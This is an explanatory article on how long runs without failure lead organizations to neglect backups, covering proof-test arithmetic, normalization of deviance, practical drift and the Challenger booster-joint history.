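# How long periods without failure erode backups: complacency, normalized deviance and practical drift

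## What a fallback is and how it can lapse unnoticed

Organizations that depend on a machine, a computer system or a routine usually keep a fallback, which is equipment, a procedure or a human skill that can do the job when the main system cannot. Hospitals have standby generators, rocket boosters have spare seals, and airlines expect pilots who fly mostly on autopilot to be able to fly by hand. Engineers, sociologists and psychologists have taken an interest in what happens to fallbacks when the main system works for years, largely because some well-known disasters came after long runs of success. The usual explanation is that the success is partly to blame, because it leads people to trust a fallback they have not tested, neglect it, or conclude that they can do without it. The evidence for this explanation is uneven, and it is hard to weigh without fairly exact terms.

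Suppose the staff of a hospital ward have worked from electronic health records (EHRs) for six years. Doctors order drugs and receive laboratory results on screen. A cupboard holds blank paper charts, medication forms and a binder of instructions for when the computers are down. The fallback consists of these supplies and the nurses' ability to run the ward with them. American hospitals have official advice on this in *Contingency Planning* (2025), one of the SAFER guides, a set of checklists that healthcare organizations use to assess the safety of their own record systems. The Texas Medical Association's *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime* lists some of the recommendations, including keeping paper forms on hand, reviewing recovery plans yearly, and training and testing staff in downtime procedures.

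Suppose too that the computers have never gone down for more than a moment. A demand is an occasion when people really need the fallback, here an outage long enough that the ward has to chart on paper. There has been none in six years. Those years are a failure-free period, a stretch without serious failure, whether or not there are warning signs. Meanwhile the ward has bought new infusion pumps, and the old medication form has no space for their settings. This is a latent failure, a fault in a fallback that stays hidden until a test or a demand. The staff could find it with a proof test, which reveals latent failures by making the fallback do its job. They would turn the screens off for a shift and chart on paper. Counting the forms in the cupboard would not reveal the fault, because unusable forms would be counted too.

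The ward would most like to know the fallback's unavailability, the probability that it will not work when needed. The IADC Lexicon's *Unavailability* entry, using a definition from a 2013 technical report by the standards body ISO, formally defines this as the probability that an item is not "in a state to perform as required at a given instant". Engineers who design safety shutdown systems call the same quantity the probability of failure on demand.

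### What happens between tests

The arithmetic is clearest for equipment. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets it out for chemical plants in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. Components fail at random. Some dangerous failures trigger an alarm; the rest stay undetected, and the chance that one has already happened rises with time until somebody finds and repairs it. If undetected failures arrive at a steady rate of λ per year and staff test every T years, unavailability climbs from near zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. On average it is

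unavailability ≈ λT / 2

provided that λT is small, repairs are quick and the test catches every fault.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies this to a shut-off valve, using illustrative figures. The valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant can test it fully only during a shutdown every four years. Its average unavailability is 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 0.032. If operators also move the valve part of the way every three months, they catch faults that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year but miss others that occur at 0.007 a year. Average unavailability falls to 0.015. Repeating the partial test more often barely reduces it further, because the faults that only the full test can find contribute 0.014. Similarly, a ward that counts its forms every week but never charts from them will miss problems that only charting would reveal.

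Without tests, the probability keeps rising. At the same failure rate, a valve that nobody had tested for twenty years would have about a 27 percent chance of having failed.

If a plant needs the valve once in fifty years and the valve's unavailability is 0.032, the valve will be unavailable when needed about once in 1,600 years. If it has already failed and nobody knows, that becomes once in fifty years. In either case, operators in the control room could see the same steady gauges for decades. HSE says proof tests are meant to reveal dangerous failures before a real demand does, and its rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one. For a ward that expects a long outage every six years, that product is about 0.04 with a quarterly drill. With a drill every six years it is one, and an outage is as likely as a drill to reveal the fault.

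### Three histories behind a clean record

"Six years without a failure" can describe quite different histories, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

In the simplest case, the main system never fails and nobody uses the fallback. A hospital whose computers never fail learns something about the computers, though how much is a question of probability, but it learns nothing about the paper charts it keeps as a fallback. People tend to credit the record to the whole arrangement ("we have been safe with this set-up for six years") when it reflects only the computers' performance.

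Sometimes the main system partly fails, but the fallback or luck prevents harm. For example, a hospital's electronic records might go down for forty minutes at three in the morning without any patient being harmed. If the nurses switched to paper charts and these worked, the hospital knows that the charts can support a quiet ward for forty minutes, but not whether they can support a full one for two days. If no patient happened to need a new drug before the records came back, the event was a near miss, meaning that it could have ended in serious failure and did not, partly by chance. The charts are then as untested as before. The incident log may read "outage, no harm" in both cases, so even a careful reader could take the entry as proof that the fallback works or that it nearly failed. Someone has to find out how much was luck to tell which is right.

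In other periods, warning signs do appear and people judge them acceptable. Suppose the ward's computer prints a list of current medications every evening for use in an outage, and one evening the list is several hours out of date. The technicians fix it. It prints correctly for a month, then goes stale again, and by the second year everyone regards this as a known quirk of the printer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process normalization of deviance: a departure from a standard comes to count as acceptable because no disaster follows. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, whose booster seals had shown damage on earlier flights. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes signals of danger that were mixed, because a clean flight followed a bad one; weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur; or so frequent that the machine seemed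 to be behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the problem was no threat. The stale list could give all three kinds of signal. The hospital learns only that it can manage with a stale list in the conditions it has met so far. It doesn't know how close it came to the limit, or what would happen on a night when a dozen patients changed wards. Unlike the hospital whose computers never faltered, this one had evidence of a weakness, but took it as a sign that the backup was safe.

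Practical drift is a related idea. Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, defined it in his book *Friendly Fire* as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Practice has drifted if the binder still requires the evening list but the nurses have stopped filing it because it takes ten minutes and nobody looks at it. This can happen without any warning sign or deliberate decision.

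The two ideas overlap less than current usage suggests. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, reports that NASA decisions outsiders took for rule violations had followed NASA's rules, so deviance can become normal while everyone complies with procedure. Later writers often use her phrase for plain rule-breaking. Baron (2018), in *Procedural Drift*, applies it to aircraft mechanics who skip an inspection because "it never leaks", and the short definition in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* also includes deviations from safety protocols.

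Most people call all of this complacency, a looser term for checking or preparing less than the risk warrants after a run of good results. The term is disputed, with some reason. Applying it requires knowing how much checking the risk warranted, and people tend to decide that after an accident, when whatever the staff did looks like too little. The term also doesn't specify whether ignorance, habit or a tight budget caused the shortfall.

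### Four ways to lose a fallback

Some fallbacks never worked. An electrician wires the generator's transfer switch backwards, or the first draft of the paper chart leaves out allergies, and nobody properly tests either one. Such a fallback is unavailable from the first day, so the formula above, which starts near zero, understates its unavailability. The time to catch the fault is when the work is finished, with a functional check. Baron, writing about aircraft maintenance, says this check is often the last chance to catch an error, and his own estimate is that it was omitted in at least half of all maintenance-related accidents. Sometimes a full check is impossible. HSE gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would destroy, and notes that other tests would expose workers to toxic or pressurized material, or can't be done while the plant is running.

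Other fallbacks worked once but decayed, as when batteries lose charge, rubber hardens or phone lists go out of date. The formula fits this kind of loss best. It fits less well when the fallback stays the same but the world around it changes, as with the medication form and the new pumps, because one purchase can make every copy of the form useless at once.

Even when a fallback is in good order, an organization can lose the skill to use it, through staff turnover as well as forgetting. After six years of turnover, many of the nurses may never have charted on paper, and the few who have may all work days. A drill tests the skill and, unlike a valve test, partly restores it. But nurses who know the date can read the binder the night before, which makes the result a poor guide to how they would perform in an unannounced outage.

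Finally, somebody may remove the fallback as unnecessary. A hospital that needs a cupboard may throw out the paper forms inside because nobody has opened it since the computers came. The person who cleared it knows the forms are gone, but colleagues on the next ward may still count on them. A removal tends to leave a memo or a budget line, so investigators can probably find it more easily than the gradual loss of a skill. One loss can also lead to another. If a hospital drops its drills, it will in time have nurses who cannot use the forms, and throwing the forms out will then seem reasonable.

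### Mistaken belief and deliberate saving

People can let a fallback lapse in any of these ways by mistake or knowingly. They may wrongly believe that it works or that it will never be needed, or they may know, at least roughly, that they are giving up protection to save money, time or staff. The type of lapse does not show which is the case. A manager who clears the cupboard may sincerely think the computers cannot fail, and somebody may have cancelled a seemingly forgotten drill to save on overtime.

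Deliberately saving money on a fallback can be sound. The expected harm depends on how often the fallback is needed, how likely it is to be unavailable and how bad the outcome would be. If it is rarely needed and the outcome would be mild, a yearly drill can cost more than it is worth. The right remedy for a lapse depends on what the managers would have done if a proof test had shown them the fallback's true state. If they would have repaired it, they were mistaken about its condition, and testing is a good remedy. If they would have left it alone, more test results will change little, and the remedy has to be money, a regulator or someone inside the organization with the authority to refuse the saving.

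Evidence gathered afterwards often cannot show whether people misjudged a risk or knowingly accepted it to save money. A run of good years lowers their estimate of the risk and also makes cuts easier to justify, and in either case the files show fewer tests and a smaller budget. Vaughan faces this difficulty in explaining why some of NASA's safety reforms after Challenger had come undone before the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Such backsliding is usually blamed on laxity and forgetting, but she writes that it is not possible to know how far this was true of NASA, because budget decisions by the White House and Congress had also undermined the reforms. The budget can also affect how people judge risk. In her account of the Challenger decisions, Vaughan argues that cost and schedule pressure had shaped what managers and engineers honestly believed was an acceptable risk.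 She had started from the official report, which suggested that managers knowingly took a chance, but the underlying records persuaded her that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

Each kind of evidence on this subject has different limits. Probability theory can quantify how much a clean record proves, given assumptions about how failures arise, but it cannot predict what people will conclude from the record. Accident investigators can trace one lapse in great detail, but they already know the outcome and seldom examine organizations that behaved the same way without having an accident. Experimenters can vary a run of good results and measure how caution changes, usually with volunteers, at low stakes and over hours rather than years. Statistical studies of many organizations can show whether accidents become more likely as time passes since the last one, but not what state the fallbacks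 were in. Field researchers can test real fallbacks and watch real staff in a limited number of places, though they may still not learn why a fallback lapsed. Research on automation can measure how people's checking and skills change when a machine takes over the work, but it is unclear how far those findings apply to a spare seal or a box of paper charts.

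## What a record without failures can prove

NASA flew the space shuttle 24 times and brought every crew home before it lost Challenger in January 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986) lists four orbital tests, after which NASA declared the shuttle "operational", and then 20 more missions. This record puts an upper limit on how dangerous the shuttle can plausibly have been, but that limit is higher than most people would guess.

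To find it, assume that every flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, and that no flight affects the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a loss is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes, and by convention statisticians reject any value of p that would produce so clean a run less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the ceiling:

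p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 24 flights, the exact formula gives 11.7 percent and the shortcut gives 12.5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the record therefore excluded only loss rates above about 12 percent per flight. The true rate could have been much lower, but if it had been higher, NASA would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

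After the four test flights, the ceiling was 53 percent. NASA had plenty of other evidence by then, since it had planned more than a thousand tests and data collection procedures for those flights, but the count of safe returns alone added very little.

### Estimates a thousandfold apart

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's director of shuttle operations, recalls a different official figure, 1 in 10,000, in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The article also reports that a contractor's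 study for NASA right after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78.

Earlier rocket flights offered another way to estimate the risk. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of them. Feynman set aside the early failures of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for a mature rocket. Engineers might get it below 1 in 100 by choosing and inspecting parts with great care. The shuttle had two solid rockets, so a rate of 1 in 50 for each means a rocket would fail on about 1 in 25 flights, before counting anything else that could go wrong.

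A quarter of a century later, Teri Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous the flights had been. The published figures differ slightly. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce a figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A collectSPACE news report about a NASA study of the same kind gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. All these estimates come from a model that its builders had corrected to account for two known disasters.

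The table shows how likely 24 flights without a loss would have been under each estimate.

| Chance of loss per flight | Whose estimate | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers, in Feynman | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | NASA before the accident, in the Los Angeles Times | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Engineers, in Feynman | 79% |
| 1 in 78 | Contractor's study, in the Los Angeles Times | 73% |
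| 1 in 25 | Two mature solid rockets, from Feynman | 38% |
| 1 in 12 | Hindsight, in Benjamin and colleagues | 12% |
| 1 in 9, later 1 in 10 | Hindsight, in collectSPACE | 7% |

The record was consistent with all of these estimates. It made the managers' figure only slightly more likely than the engineers', because 24 safe flights were probable under either one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should have ended up at about 56 to 44 in the managers' favor. To support the engineers' figure at 95 percent confidence, NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss. The managers' figure would have required about 300,000, or some 820 years of daily launches.

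The managers therefore needed some other basis for their number, and Feynman could not find a good one. NASA argued in its documents that statistics from unmanned rockets did not apply, because the chance of success on a vehicle carrying people "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be. In the same documents, NASA appealed to its own history of success, so it was rejecting one historical record while relying on another. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, official policy had favored "engineering judgment" over "probability numbers", so NASA had failed to collect the test and flight data needed for a statistical estimate.

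A count of losses also leaves out most of what happens on a flight. Feynman argued that if the true risk is not tiny, near failures and smaller troubles will turn up within a reasonable number of flights, as the damage to the shuttle's booster seals had. Failures that people survive are much more informative than successes. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so this comes to 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Existing estimates of this risk also varied widely. Engineers at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, those engineers' managers at 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

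### Why an idle fallback has no record

Every shuttle flight at least tested the whole vehicle, but a fallback that sits unused has no trials, so n is zero. Since (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for every value of p, the method can't rule out any unavailability for the fallback, even 100 percent.

It is tempting to think that the main system's good years must count for something here. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why they don't. Say the staff of the hospital ward with the cupboard of paper charts think there is an 80 percent chance that the charts would work. The computers then run for six years without an outage. Call the chance of such a run q. It depends on the servers and the power supply and has nothing to do with the state of the forms, so q is the same whether the charts are good or useless. The revised belief is

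0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2q) = 0.8

and q cancels out. The staff should be exactly as confident as they were at the start, or less so, because the forms have had six years in which to go out of date.

In Feynman's account, four identical computers flew the shuttle, and a fifth, loaded only with the programs for ascent and descent, could take over if more than two of them failed. A flight on which all four worked was no evidence that the fifth could have brought the crew home.

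There is a partial exception when the same technicians maintain both the main system and the fallback. A long run without trouble may then be evidence that they are careful, and careful people probably keep better fallbacks. But this inference fails if they focus on the equipment that people complain about.

Proof tests supply the missing trials, but slowly. One success lowers the ceiling on the failure rate to 95 percent, and a year of successful monthly tests lowers it to 22 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a single fallback fails no more than one time in a hundred would take 299 successes in a row, or 25 years of monthly tests. Feynman makes a similar complaint about the rule for certifying the shuttle's engines, which required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the certified time. He asked what would follow if a third engine failed early. On the count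 alone, two successes exclude only failure rates above 78 percent.

Even tests that prove little lower unavailability, because they let staff find and repair faults.

### Ten quiet years, tested and untested

Let latent failures arrive at a steady rate of r a year (the λ of the earlier formula). To find the chance that a fallback is still sound after t years, cut the time into m short slices. The chance of a failure in any one slice is about rt/m, so the chance of getting through them all is (1 − rt/m)^m. As the slices get thinner this approaches exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. A fallback that was sound at the start and that nobody has tested since therefore has an unavailability of

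1 − exp(−rt)

If a test is done every T years, the curve restarts from zero each time. Over a short interval the curve is nearly straight, so its average is about rT/2, the formula already used for HSE's valve.

Two hypothetical hospitals have the same computers and the same paper fallback. Each can expect one long outage a decade, or 0.1 demands on the fallback a year, and latent faults appear in the fallback at a rate of 0.05 a year. These figures are invented but plausible. One hospital runs a full proof test of the fallback every year, and the other never does.

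At the hospital that tests, average unavailability is 0.05 × 1 / 2, or 2.5 percent. At the other, unavailability after ten years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39 percent. Multiplying these figures by the demand rate gives the yearly risk of losing both systems at once, which is 0.0025 at the first hospital (about once in 400 years) and 0.039 at the second (about once in 25 years).

Each hospital has a 37 percent chance, exp(−1), of going ten years without any demand on its backup. If both do, their records are identical, with no outages and no patients harmed for lack of a fallback. A manager comparing them would see only that one hospital had spent money on ten tests.

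A record that counts only accidents, in which a hospital loses both systems, is hardly any better at distinguishing hospitals that test from those that never do. Some hospitals will have outages during the decade, but the fallback will still work in most of them. About 85 in 100 hospitals that never test would get through ten years without an accident, compared with about 98 in 100 that test yearly. An inspector who thought a hospital equally likely to be either kind could raise the probability that it tests only from 50 to 54 percent after learning that it had gone ten years without an accident.

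### How far to relax

Ten years without a failure are still evidence about the demand rate, which is how often the backup is needed. An organization that ignored this evidence would keep paying for protection it needs less than it thought.

A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express a belief about an unknown rate in numbers. Its two parameters act like a count of demands and the years over which they were counted. Gamma(1, 10 years) represents evidence equivalent to one demand in ten years, which gives an estimate of 1/10, or 0.1 a year. Each real demand then adds one to the first parameter, and each real year adds one to the second. Ten years with no demand change the belief to Gamma(1, 20 years), so the hospital is right to halve its estimate to 0.05 a year.

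At the hospital that never tests, though, the fallback has been decaying the whole time. Its yearly risk of losing both systems is now 0.05 × 0.39, or about 0.02. That is half the estimate before anybody revised the demand rate, but still about eight times the tested system's initial risk. If there continue to be no demands, the yearly risk peaks in about the seventeenth year and then slowly falls, because the estimated demand rate keeps dropping while the fallback can hardly get any worse. It would take nearly 400 years without a demand to bring the risk back to 0.0025.

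What the good decade does justify is a longer interval between tests. With demands at 0.05 a year, the hospital can test every two years and run the same risk as it did at the start with yearly tests. If it wants the lowest total cost, it should stretch the interval less than that. Say each test costs c and each loss of both systems costs H. With demand rate d, the yearly bill is c/T + drTH/2, which is smallest when

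T = √(2c / (drH))

Halving d multiplies the best interval between tests by the square root of two, so if yearly tests had been ideal for a hospital, it should now test about every 17 months.

The estimate halves only if the hospital knew little beforehand. If its original estimate of 0.1 outages a year came from ten outages in a hundred years of records at similar hospitals, the belief is Gamma(10, 100 years), and ten quiet years lower the estimate only to 0.091. People who greatly change their view of a risk after one good decade are in effect claiming that they had almost no other information about it. Even under the vaguer belief that produces the halving, there is still about a 14 percent chance after the ten years that the true rate is above 0.1.

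Sometimes it makes financial sense to drop the fallback altogether. Its average yearly value is the demand rate times the harm it would prevent times the chance that it works. If a long outage without a fallback costs the hospital $1 million more than one with a fallback, a tested fallback is worth about $97,500 a year at the original demand rate and about $49,000 after the quiet decade. If keeping and testing it costs $70,000 a year, it was worth having at the original rate but no longer is. The calculation is more reliable when the hospital has a reason besides the clean record to believe the demand rate has fallen, such as having installed a second data center. It also applies only to losses that the hospital could survive and that can reasonably be measured in money. Where a failure could kill many people, the harm from a small error in the estimated demand rate can outweigh everything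 saved on tests.

A hospital that stops testing its fallback still pays to store it, but after ten years has 61 percent of the protection its staff believe they have.

NASA checked the space shuttle's software thoroughly, and an independent group took the customer's role and tried to break each release. The testers had found unexpected errors only about six times, and managers had begun to suggest that such expensive tests were unnecessary so late in the program. Feynman objected that the software kept changing to suit new payloads, and that even a small change could upset another part of a program. The low error count came partly from tests of code that NASA no longer flew. He thought the way to save money was to ask for fewer changes.

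### Where the assumptions give way

The two-hospital calculation assumes that tests find every fault, but they can miss some, as in HSE's shut-off valve example. If the yearly test catches only four faults in five, the rest accumulate as if there were no tests, and after ten years unavailability is about 11 percent instead of 2.5 percent. Tests can also do harm by wearing equipment out or leaving it wrongly set, which the formula doesn't account for.

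It also assumes that whatever stops the main system does not disable the fallback. A flood that damages the computers may also soak the cupboard where the fallback is kept. If one outage in twenty disables the fallback too, those outages add 0.005 a year to the risk of losing both systems, which is twice the original 0.0025. No amount of testing would reveal this added risk.

People also have to estimate the failure rate itself from the faults they know about. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Challenger flight the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time, mainly because of dangers that the loss of two shuttles later exposed. They find a similar gap for nuclear power. A well-known American study of the 1970s predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and the world has had three in about 15,000. If latent faults in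 the paper fallback were five times as common as the hospitals think, unavailability would be about 12 percent with yearly tests and 92 percent after ten years without tests.

The assumption most open to challenge is that rates stay constant, because people react to success. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, set out three theories of what a past success implies for the next attempt. The first is that it implies nothing, as with dice. The second is that success makes the next success less likely because people grow confident and ease off, while failure makes it more likely by prompting them to fix things. The third is that success makes further success more likely because it reflects or builds competence, and failure is a bad sign.

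The gamma calculation can look like the last of these theories, but it is compatible with the dice. The hospital's estimate of the demand rate falls with every quiet year because the hospital is learning more about the rate, even if the rate itself stays the same. Trouble starts when people mistake the lower estimate for an improvement in the system and take more risk because of it. In Starbuck and Milliken's account of Challenger, repeated success changed what decision-makers believed about their chances. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflicted, then kept adjusting the system in light of experience. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning, and argue that it lowers the real chance of success and continues until something serious fails.

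The shuttle's estimated risk history supports parts of this. Hamlin found that the risk "did not improve appreciably during the first 25 flights" because NASA had not dealt with its main sources, so 24 successes did little to make the vehicle safer. The risk fell in steps after the two accidents. It also rose at times, sometimes because NASA had traded safety margin for performance, which fits the fine-tuning argument, and sometimes for outside reasons. For example, Benjamin and colleagues report that when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a government directive, more debris struck the orbiter and the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80 percent.

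Other rockets did become safer as they flew. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved over about 40 flights, and they credit the policy of removing each hidden fault as soon as it became apparent. This kind of learning from failure may not happen everywhere. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which corrects the usual statistical method, finds no direct evidence of it in liver transplantation.

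No number of successes can rule out fine-tuning. A vehicle might start with a 1 percent chance of loss, and its team might cut a little more margin after each safe return, so that the risk grows by a tenth every time. By the 25th flight, the risk would be nearly 10 percent. The vehicle would still have about a 40 percent chance of reaching that flight without a loss, and a team that judged the risk only by its successes would have lowered its estimate after each one.

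## Challenger and Columbia: how warning signs became acceptable

The joint that failed on Challenger had a backup seal, and engineers had argued since before the shuttle first flew about whether it worked. Each of the shuttle's two boosters was built from steel segments stacked at the launch site. Where two segments met, a rim on the upper one (the tang) fitted into a groove in the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around this "field joint" to keep burning gas from escaping, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. The designers intended the primary ring to seal the joint alone and the secondary ring to take over if the primary failed.

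Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, had modeled them on the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket with one O-ring in each joint, and added a second ring as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reports that NASA officials praised the second ring when they chose Thiokol in 1973. They thought it made the joint more reliable, and it allowed a simple leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the rings to see whether they held. But the second ring also needed a longer tang, which bent more easily under pressure and made the joint more flexible.

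### A backup without a proof test

In September 1977, engineers tested the strength of a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the pressure to push the tang and clevis together and squeeze the rings tighter. Instead, the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch, reducing the squeeze on the rings. Both rings leaked, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters. Thiokol's engineers played down the leaks, which had occurred only in the last few of 20 pressure cycles. They blamed the repetition and took the earlier cycles as evidence that the joint was sound.

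Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. In October 1977 he called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then wrote two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to his superiors. In the first, in January 1978, they warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In the second, a year later, they objected that the opening joint could lift the secondary ring completely off the surface it had to seal against. The commission found no reply, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. In February 1979 Ray took the problem to two seal manufacturers, and staff at one told him the gap was larger than any they had experience with.

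Marshall's managers kept the design mainly because motors kept passing their firing tests. By 1980 Thiokol had fired seven full-size motors on the ground without a leak. These tests gave some evidence that the primary ring worked, but under favorable conditions, since the motors lay on their sides and engineers had crawled inside to pack extra putty into the gaps. They gave almost no evidence about the secondary ring, which is needed only when the primary fails.

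In 1980 a committee that NASA had set up to decide whether the shuttle was fit to fly recommended bursting a booster case with one O-ring removed. If the primary ring had been the one removed, this would have been a proof test of the backup. NASA replied that its earlier burst tests, together with others under way on a lighter case, met the intent of the request, and that its specialists had found the safety factors adequate. The committee accepted the answer. Its members were not sure that the second ring was a backup. Somebody had told them by telephone that the second ring was mainly there to test the first and that redundancy was not required. George Hardy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the commission that this idea was "totally foreign" to him.

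NASA graded shuttle parts by what would happen if they failed. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and Criticality 1R if it had a backup that would also have to fail. In an entry dated November 24, 1980, NASA rated the joint 1R. Yet according to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once pressure in the motor passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum, and nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed after that. When the commission showed this wording to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, he said he would have rated the joint 1.

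The shuttle first flew in April 1981. On its second flight, STS-2, that November, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in a field joint of a recovered booster. Michigan Public (2026) describes gas burning past the ring on that flight, but the commission's records show only erosion, which suggests that the primary ring held and that the flight did not test the secondary. Managers did not raise the damage at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

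More tests in 1982 finally convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring stopped working at 40 percent of maximum pressure. On December 17 they changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1. The program's rules required systems like this one to survive a failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two officials told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this, saying he had relied on the 1980 committee's review and that people regarded the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

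The stricter rating changed little, and documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the old one long afterwards. Glynn Lunney, who as program manager had been involved in approving the waiver, said he had expected the backup to be there except when small errors in the dimensions of the parts added up badly. Rogers asked him whether any experience had shown this, and Lunney said he knew of none.

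The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reverses the order of the ratings, saying that NASA raised the joint to Criticality 1 and later demoted it to 1R. The Rogers Commission is probably right, because it quotes the dated entries, and the documents that kept the old label may explain the confusion. The order matters because the board uses the demotion as a parallel with Columbia, where managers did lower the official status of a hazard. According to the commission's evidence, NASA officially recognized that the joint had no dependable backup, but its managers kept counting on one.

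### Judging each flight by the last

Damage to the field joints was rare until 1984, when a change in how technicians tested the joints helped make it common. Technicians had been checking the rings with air at 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, but the putty could hold back that much air, so a ring that did not seal could still pass. In February 1984, for flight 41-B, they raised the pressure to 200. The stronger blast left holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings at ignition. Only one of the first nine flights had damaged a field joint, but more than half did after the change. Lawrence Mulloy, who had taken over the boosters at Marshall in late 1982, agreed under questioning by the commission that the check could cause the damage. NASA kept the higher pressure to be sure that the joints passed. But technicians did the check before launch, with the joint at rest, so it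 could not show whether the secondary ring would seal once the joint had opened.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan 1996; enlarged ed. 2015) describes this history as a cycle that NASA repeated. A signal of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. After mission 41-B, for example, technicians found charred O-rings. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall began tracking the problem. Engineers calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed in the laboratory. At the final review, managers therefore agreed to fly again and accept some erosion. The next mission launched a week later and returned with more damage.

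The original expectation was that hot gas would never touch the rings. The table, drawn from the Rogers Commission's report, lists later findings and what reviewers did about them. The nozzle joint connects the motor to its exhaust nozzle and also has two rings.

| Flight | What engineers found | How reviewers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Erosion of 0.053 inch on a primary ring | Did not discuss it before the next flight |
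| 41-B, February 1984 | Charred primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted it because the calculated maximum was less than a ring had survived in the laboratory |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot behind primary rings and the first sign of heat on a secondary ring | Accepted it, citing brief exposure and redundancy |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A nozzle primary ring that never sealed, with 0.171 inch gone | Blamed the weaker leak check still in use on nozzles, and strengthened it |
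| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle erosion and soot in field joints | Did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight |

Every row in the table records a failure by the original standard. Reviewers instead asked whether the latest damage was within what they had already seen or calculated, and each flight they accepted added to that experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares this experience to "an elastic waistband". Even NASA's formal procedure for holding back a launch worked this way. After the nozzle ring failed on 51-B, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, but Mulloy waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. He told the commission that a constraint obliged reviewers to check whether new findings were "within our experience base".

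Procedure only partly explains why nobody went back to the original standard. Vaughan argues that a first acceptance sets a precedent, that people become committed to a decision once colleagues know about it, and that newcomers inherit the result along with the reasoning for it. The way the engineers got their information also encouraged small repairs. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* (Hond, 2025) explains that they could not observe the rings in flight, so they waited for the boosters to come back, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. The next safe return then looked like proof that the fix had worked.

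Changing a standard in light of experience can be reasonable, because designers cannot foresee everything and a laboratory test on a damaged ring is evidence of how much damage a ring can take. But the 0.090-inch limit left a margin of only about 5 percent, and it applied only if the primary ring sealed. On 51-B the primary ring did not seal, and the erosion was nearly twice the limit. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why this had not made him doubt the same analysis for the field joints. He answered that those joints had already undergone the stronger leak check.

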